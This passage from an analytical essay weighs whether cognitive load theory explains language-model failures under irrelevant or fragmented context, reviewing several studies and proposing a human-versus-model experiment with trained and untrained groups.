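The second measure was the perplexity of the correct answer. On hard tasks, more detailed instructions lowered it at first, to 85.4, but two even longer sets raised it again, to 92.5 and 100.7. Shang and colleagues interpret the rise as extraneous load. It might also reflect a difference in style, because the correct answer was a fixed text. Instructions to use several named reasoning methods make that text a less likely response, whether or not the model is overloaded. Shang and colleagues call the theory a "design lens", not a mechanism.

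*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* makes a much weaker inference. Its test, Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation (ICE), mixes irrelevant text into questions that require combining several facts. Two models named in the abstract and a third in the results table, Llama-3-70B, scored 0% in every condition. The paper attributes these scores to questions that exceeded the models' capacity for intrinsic load. But a model can also score 0% because it lacks the facts or doesn't write the answer in the exact form that the scoring requires. The paper acknowledges that these scores can't show the effect of extraneous load, since irrelevant text couldn't lower them any further.

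The best evidence in the study comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score fell from 85% with no irrelevant text to 72% when 80% of the text was irrelevant. It scored 82% with neutral filler of the same length, so length probably explains only a little of the drop. However, the 13-point drop doesn't match the paper's reported loss of 0.3 points for each percentage point of irrelevant text, which would total 24 points.

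There is decent evidence that irrelevant or badly arranged text harms models, but very little that a single quantity called load explains the harm. Gupta and colleagues trained a detector on the internal effects of four kinds of bad presentation and found that it often failed to recognise a fifth kind.

### Is the analogy worth keeping?

The best reason to keep the analogy is that it helps researchers choose what to vary. Gupta and colleagues took the five factors in their benchmark from research on people. The tests with sums of four and five numbers came from Halford's work on relational complexity, and Gong's lures came from psychologists' experiments on human memory. Researchers who thought of a context window only as storage might have tested little besides its length. Cognitive load theory, unlike treewidth, also accounts for what the solver already knows.

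Most of the successful predictions about models don't need cognitive load theory. If we know which relations between parts of a task are split across steps, and how reliably the message between steps preserves them, we can predict when a pipeline will lose accuracy without referring to memory. Wu, Wang and colleagues' formula gives the best number of reasoning steps from two error rates. MAKER's voting rule needs only the chance of getting a step right. These figures are also easier to measure than load, and developers can act on them directly.

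The critics' case is weaker than it looks, though. Error rates predict well partly because researchers first measure them on the same task, whereas the theory is supposed to make predictions before anyone has run the model. Graph measures only work for tasks that can be written as a set of constraints. Nobody seems to have compared the accounts on the same new tasks, so the claim that the simpler measures predict as well is still a guess, though I think it's a good one for models. I would use the theory to choose experiments and the error rates to decide how to build the system.

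### An experiment that could decide

Few researchers have given people and models the same task under the same changes in load. Emura and Sugawara (2026) did so in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* by putting sums between the words of a sentence. Participants had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence. Some sentences were implausible, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender."

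People under cognitive load tend to rely on plausibility instead of a sentence's literal meaning. In this experiment, the gap between their accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences grew from 2.5 points without sums to 6.4 points when they had to solve sums. Three of the seven models showed a similar shift. The other four did worse on implausible sentences when sums were present, even when told to ignore them, so the presence of the sums was enough to lower their accuracy. The human result is only suggestive, because 14 of the 33 people passed the screening and the researchers ran no significance test on their answers.

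A better test of the analogy would use puzzles with invented rules, so that neither people nor models could know them beforehand. The puzzles would all be the same length but vary in the number of relations between their parts. Some participants would get the whole puzzle and others would get it in parts, with fixed-format messages between them. Researchers would also vary whether people could keep looking at the text, and whether models could see all of it or only four short notes. The easiest puzzles should be hard enough that nobody gets them all right, and the hardest should still be solvable.

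Half of the people and half of the models would first train on the rules. This training is the most important part of the design because it changes a puzzle's element interactivity without changing its graph. The untrained group could use a rule sheet, which should let them do single steps as accurately as the trained group. If error rates on single steps fully explain performance, the two groups should do equally well on the full puzzles. Cognitive load theory predicts instead that the untrained group will fall further behind as the number of relations grows.

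The experiment would need roughly 700 answers in each condition to reliably detect a ten-point difference in how much the extra relations lower the two groups' accuracy, assuming accuracy is around 65%. It would need more if each person answers many questions. Supporters of each account should write down the accuracy they expect in every condition before the main run.

If the untrained people fall behind but the untrained models don't, the theory is right about learners and we should stop using it to explain models. If both fall behind, the analogy between learners and models is better than I expect. If neither does, simple error rates might be enough for people too, at least on puzzles like these.
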